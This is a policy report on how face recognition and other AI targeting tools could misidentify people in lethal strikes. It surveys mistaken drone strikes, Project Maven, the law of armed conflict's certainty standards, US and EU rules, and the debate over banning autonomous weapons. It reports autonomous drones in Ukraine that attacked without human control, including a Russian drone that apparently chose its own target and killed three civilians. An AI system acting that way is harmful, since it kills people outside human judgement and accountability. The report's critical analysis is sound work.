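On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, the US military followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Intelligence had suggested that the local branch of Islamic State would use such a car in an attack. A drone strike then killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, including seven children. The military at first defended the strike, then admitted in September that it was a mistake. After a review, the Air Force attributed the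 mistake to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours without correcting the error, because it kept interpreting ordinary behaviour in light of the same suspicion. Face recognition would probably not have helped, because the team was looking for the driver of a certain kind of car and had no photograph of a named suspect to compare with Ahmadi's face.

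Other strikes did involve mistaken identity. In 2024, US Central Command acknowledged that a strike in Syria the year before had killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, after US forces misidentified their intended al-Qaeda target. *The Takhar Attack* (2011), by Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, investigates a 2010 air strike on an election convoy in Afghanistan. US forces had tracked a phone and believed its user, Zabet Amanullah, was a Taliban leader living under another name. Clark found that Amanullah and the Taliban leader were different men and that the Taliban leader was still alive. A good face comparison might have exposed either mistake if the operators had a clear image and a correctly labelled portrait.

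Drone Wars' *FoI challenge shows MoD claim of “thousands of cutting edge” drones* reports that the French military described the target of a January 2021 air strike in Mali as a suspicious gathering. UN investigators found that it was a wedding attended by about 100 people, five of them alleged members of an armed group, and that 19 of the 22 dead were civilians. The error concerned the status of a whole group, so recognising individual guests might have shown that most were not on any list, but could not have established which were civilians.

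These cases do not give an error rate for human identification, because nobody has published a count of correctly identified people from comparable strikes. Investigators are also more likely to examine a strike after relatives or journalists dispute it.

### Strikes that involved object detection

Reports of AI in targeting can easily be mistaken for reports of face recognition, as in the case of Project Maven. This US programme uses software to find vehicles, people and other possible targets in images and video. Airwars reports that a US Central Command official publicly credited it with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The official said that the software had looked for possible threats, but did not mention identifying particular people.

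*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier strike during the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

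Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but commanders still had to establish who was inside and whether they posed a threat. A detector's accuracy therefore does not measure how often its detections lead to a lawful target.

Autonomous drones in Ukraine have also reportedly killed people without identifying them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a test from about 2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. According to the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it.

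The evidence is better for a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. The drone was aiming at tanks, so the victims' identities played no part in the targeting.

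### Claims about weapons that recognise individuals

In May 2026, a Russian military blog claimed that Ukrainian drones had begun to guide themselves towards "facial contours" and heat signatures. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* that nobody has independently verified the claim. A Ukrainian channel interpreted the same footage as showing a drone firing a directional charge from about ten metres away. Even if the Russian account were right, a drone could aim at any face it detected without identifying the person.

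In 2020, the head of the Turkish company STM said that its attack drones had face recognition. A UN panel reported the following year that forces in Libya had used the company's Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. The panel did not report that any drone had recognised a particular person.

The US Air Force has paid for a similar capability on small drones. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, it gave RealNetworks a $729,056 contract to put face recognition software on autonomous drones for special operations and surveillance. Such drones are not typically armed, but they could find a person for another weapon to attack. The contract shows that the Air Force wanted the capability, but not that the software worked at useful distances or that anyone used it in a strike. The BRIAR tests, in which even the best system missed many listed people, are better evidence of what such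 a drone could do.

### What the public record lacks

No armed force appears to have published how often it misidentifies people with the systems described here, overall or by lighting, distance or population group. The IDF says that its tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error, but gives no figures. It does not mention face recognition in its two statements about Lavender. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes Maven has aided is still classified. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where Israel used its tools, or what other intelligence the analysts combined with them.

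Some of the missing error rates may be impossible to calculate even with full access. RUSI notes +972 Magazine's claim that the Israeli military stopped carrying out damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. If so, the military had no systematic way of learning how often it had killed the wrong person. Autonomous drones could make investigations harder still. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone that works without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

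## What law and official policy require

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt about whether he is one. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that he is.

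More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not, but the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law treats the duty to verify targets as binding on every state. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual once denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed, but a July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

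These rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law allows the police or the military to kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A person's identity alone cannot meet that test, however certain the match.

### How much doubt is too much

No state interprets Article 50(1) to mean that any doubt makes a person a civilian, a rule under which soldiers could hardly ever attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

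Courts and legal experts have mostly asked what a reasonable attacker would believe. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances, but they need not meet the strict standard of a criminal trial.

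The main disagreement is whether military advantage can lower the certainty required. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a fixed threshold and let the required certainty vary with the circumstances, including the value of the target. Haque and Ferzan accept some variation but insist on a minimum.

Most military lawyers resist expressing the standard as a number. Soldiers rarely have a probability they can trust, and a figure such as 95% could make a guess seem more reliable than it is. It could also look like official permission to kill the wrong person one time in 20. These are good reasons not to give an infantryman a number, but they are weaker for recognition software, which cannot report a match without a threshold. If the lawyers don't set a limit, an engineer or a commander will in effect set one, perhaps without knowing the error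 rate it implies.

### What the rules mean for a match

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions concerns whether a person is a civilian, which a face match cannot establish. Andersin writes for the Lieber Institute that a match also cannot show whether the person has become *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or injury.

If a person's identity is the only reason to attack him, any doubt about the identity match is also doubt about whether he is a lawful target. Someone firing a mortar, by contrast, could be a lawful target whoever he is.

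An alarm in the crowd of 10,000 has a 0.68% chance of being right, which fails any version of the standard. The case is harder with the informant's report about five men, which together with an alarm made the man 94% likely to be X, if no brother was present. Some lawyers might call that a reasonable belief, while others would say a 6% chance of killing a bystander leaves substantial doubt.

Article 57 may settle such a case without any argument about percentages. If the drone can stay for another hour, a better picture or a second source is feasible, and the operators must try to get it. The duty also binds those who plan attacks. It arguably covers the choice of software, since an armed force that could test a system on local footage but doesn't has skipped a feasible check. Without that reading, a badly calibrated score of "99.9%" could make a wrongful killing look like a reasonable mistake,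 because the law judges operators on the information reasonably available to them.

The law may also restrict how an army fills its gallery. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits coercing protected civilians, in particular to obtain information. Andersin argues that forced face scans at checkpoints could breach it if a face counts as "information", which is unsettled.

### US standards of certainty

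The United States has published more about its standards than most countries, though it has changed them repeatedly. The first three rows below concern strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones.

| Standard | Certainty about the target | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Obama guidance, 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present | The Trump administration replaced it in 2017 |
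| Trump rules, 2017 | Reasonable certainty, according to press accounts | The Biden administration suspended them in 2021 and replaced them in 2022 |
| Biden memorandum, 2022 | Near certainty about the target's identity | The second Trump administration relaxed the limits in early 2025 |
| Positive identification, Iraq rules card, 2003 | Reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate | The concept remains in US military use, but current rules of engagement are mostly secret |

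The 2013 and 2022 policies also required near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. None of the four quantified its standard. If "near certainty" meant 99% and "reasonable certainty" meant 90%, moving from the first to the second would raise the share of wrong strikes from one in 100 to one in ten.

CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on strikes and widened the range of people commanders could target. The administration does not appear to have published a new standard of certainty, so outsiders cannot tell what an operator must now establish about a named target before a strike.

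The 2003 rules-of-engagement card for US troops in Iraq defined "positive identification" as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Under this definition, a soldier could positively identify a man holding a rocket launcher without knowing who he was. Even a perfect face match would not be a positive identification if the person was targeted as a member of an armed group but had since left it.

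US forces do not always try to identify people before a strike. After a briefing in October 2025 on strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the individuals on board. They relied on a connection between the boat and a listed group. Error rates for face recognition do not measure how often such a judgement is wrong.

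### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further instructions from its operator.

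The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most lethal weapons of this kind before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Congress has since enacted a provision on notifying it of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

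The directive covers weapons that attack without further human intervention and sets out how to approve them. "Appropriate" human judgement can mean a decision, taken hours before the attack, about where and when to release the weapon. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

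The drone over the yard would probably not be subject to the review. Its software puts a name on a screen and a person decides whether to fire, so it does not select and engage targets by itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to software that chooses targets and commands other weapons. The extended definition would still exclude a tool that only recommends a target to a human.

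The directive is also overdue for an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered one within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. The government does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to the policy in December 2026. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate".

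Congress may put parts of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June. The draft would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
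- proof that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The records could give investigators some of the evidence they now lack after a mistaken strike. But the office that would check performance faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House draft of the annual defence bill comes closer to covering face recognition. It calls for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover a system that shows an operator the name of a person it has identified. The bill was still before Congress in early December, The Washington Sun reported.

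New rules would help only if the Pentagon followed them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by Congress's watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included target-recognition weapons.

### What police and shops must do

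The rules for police are more explicit than those for soldiers, even though police who stop the wrong person can apologise and let them go. This is partly because people who survive a mistake can sue.

Many US police departments treat a face match only as a lead. Detroit's rules, set by a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, go further. Officers may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because a witness picked the matched person from a line-up held straight after the search. Before holding such a line-up, they need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. A similar rule for the drone would require its operators to have evidence of X's presence that did not come from his face.

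London's Metropolitan Police sets a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people scanned for live facial recognition. It publishes the threshold, the watchlist size and the number of false alerts for each deployment. In the year to September 2025 it reported ten false alerts from about 3.1 million faces, when its limit would have allowed about 3,100. Eight of the ten people were Black, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure the gap between groups.

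That limit would be far too loose for a strike. If the crowd of 10,000 included one listed man, the limit would permit ten false alarms, so even a system that never missed him would be right in only one of 11 alarms. Police can tolerate this because an officer can stop the person and ask who he is.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits acting on an identification by a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If the EU or a member state considers this requirement disproportionate, it can exempt police and border authorities. The Act also requires suppliers to state how accurate their systems are and, when appropriate, how well they perform for particular groups.

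The word "separately" matters because the value of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether both reviewers make the same errors. The reviewer in the earlier example approved 90% of correct matches and 20% of false ones, which left about 3% of approved matches correct. If a second reviewer made independent errors at the same rates, both would approve 81% of correct matches and 4% of false ones, and about 12% of the matches approved by both would be correct. If both were fooled by the same lookalikes, the second check would add almost nothing.

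The Act's rules for such high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The two-person check may therefore not bind anyone yet. Once it applies, a supermarket could need two people to confirm a match before it turns a customer away. The check will not bind the drone's operators even then, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries argue that defence is a national responsibility and that the law of armed conflict already governs it.

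The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set the most detailed of these rules in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its complaint of December 2023 described thousands of false matches, with more of them in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. One stored image produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so the company could have found the fault without identifying any customers.

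Besides the five-year ban, the order set requirements for any biometric security system Rite Aid used later. The company would have to test accuracy under conditions close to actual use, look for differences by race, sex, age and disability, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a model for others.

### Four questions for each standard

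A rule that limits misidentification needs to state how often the system may be wrong, under what conditions it must be tested, whether the limit applies to each group of people, and when the user must not act.

| Standard | Error rate | Test condition | Group breakdown | Duty to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | None | None for accuracy | None | Yes, in case of doubt |
| US near certainty, 2022 | None in figures | None | None | Yes, below near certainty |
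| US positive identification | None in figures | None | None | Yes, without reasonable certainty |
| Directive 3000.09 | None | Realistic use, adaptive opponents | Only a general aim of reducing bias | Yes, if the weapon cannot keep within set limits |
| Metropolitan Police | 1 false alert per 1,000 people | Independent tests on street video | Tested | No alert below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers declare accuracy, no fixed limit | Tests against measures set in advance | When appropriate | Yes, until two people confirm |
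| Rite Aid order | None in figures | Close to actual use | Required | Yes, shut down if risks are uncontrolled |

Only the London police have a numerical limit, and no military standard in the table requires error rates by group. The military standards include a duty to abstain, but it depends on the operator noticing doubt, and an operator who sees a high score and no error rate may not feel any. Andersin warns that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgement in this way.

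Secret rules may be more precise than the published ones. Armed forces have reason to hide exact thresholds, since an enemy who knew them could try to stay below them. But this is not a reason to withhold a maximum error rate, which reveals little about how to defeat the software.

### Three positions on lethal use

The Red Cross called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, without a person choosing that strike. This definition would cover a drone that fired by itself on a face match. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty that includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security dangers.

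The argument for a ban applies even to machines that identify people perfectly, because a man may surrender or be wounded in the seconds before an attack and a match would not show it. Machine errors also spread more widely than a single soldier's, since one bad threshold copied to 1,000 drones produces the same mistake in all of them. Testing can hardly prove very low error rates, and a ban does not rely on such proof. A ban could be hard to enforce, however, because a drone might need only a different software setting to fire without human permission, and inspectors could struggle to tell which setting is in use.

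The opposing view is that states should allow such weapons if they kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not fire first to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. The US government told other states in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Soldiers and analysts have killed the wrong people after hours of observation, as in Kabul. If using a machine would have prevented some of those deaths, refusing to use it also leads to innocent deaths.

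Nobody has shown that this condition is met for identity recognition. Armed forces have published no error rates for people or machines. If people chose the wrong man in 2% of strikes and a machine did so in 1%, investigators would typically need about 2,300 verified strikes by each to demonstrate the difference. A lower error rate could also mean more mistaken deaths if strikes became easier and therefore more frequent. For example, 300 strikes at a 1% error rate would kill the wrong man three times on average, compared with twice for 100 strikes at 2%.

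A third group would permit recognition only as support for a human decision. People and software make partly different errors, so a skilled person can catch some of the machine's mistakes. A person can also use evidence the camera lacks, such as what an informant says by phone, and can be held responsible for the decision in court. The White House memorandum likewise holds commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI at every level.

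Human approval can be a formality, though. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name was also a human in the loop. Relying on human approval requires rules about what the person must check, with what independent evidence and in how much time, and none of the military standards above provides them in any detail. CSIS worries instead about delay, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous systems in Ukraine. That is a reason to run tests now, but it does not lower the standard of evidence needed before firing at a named man.

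### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for over a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026). They did not decide whether it will be binding.

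Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so any country can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

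The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states still have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. That definition will determine whether the new rules cover face recognition. They would almost certainly cover a drone that fires on a match without human approval, but probably not one that shows the match to an operator who then has a few minutes to approve the strike.
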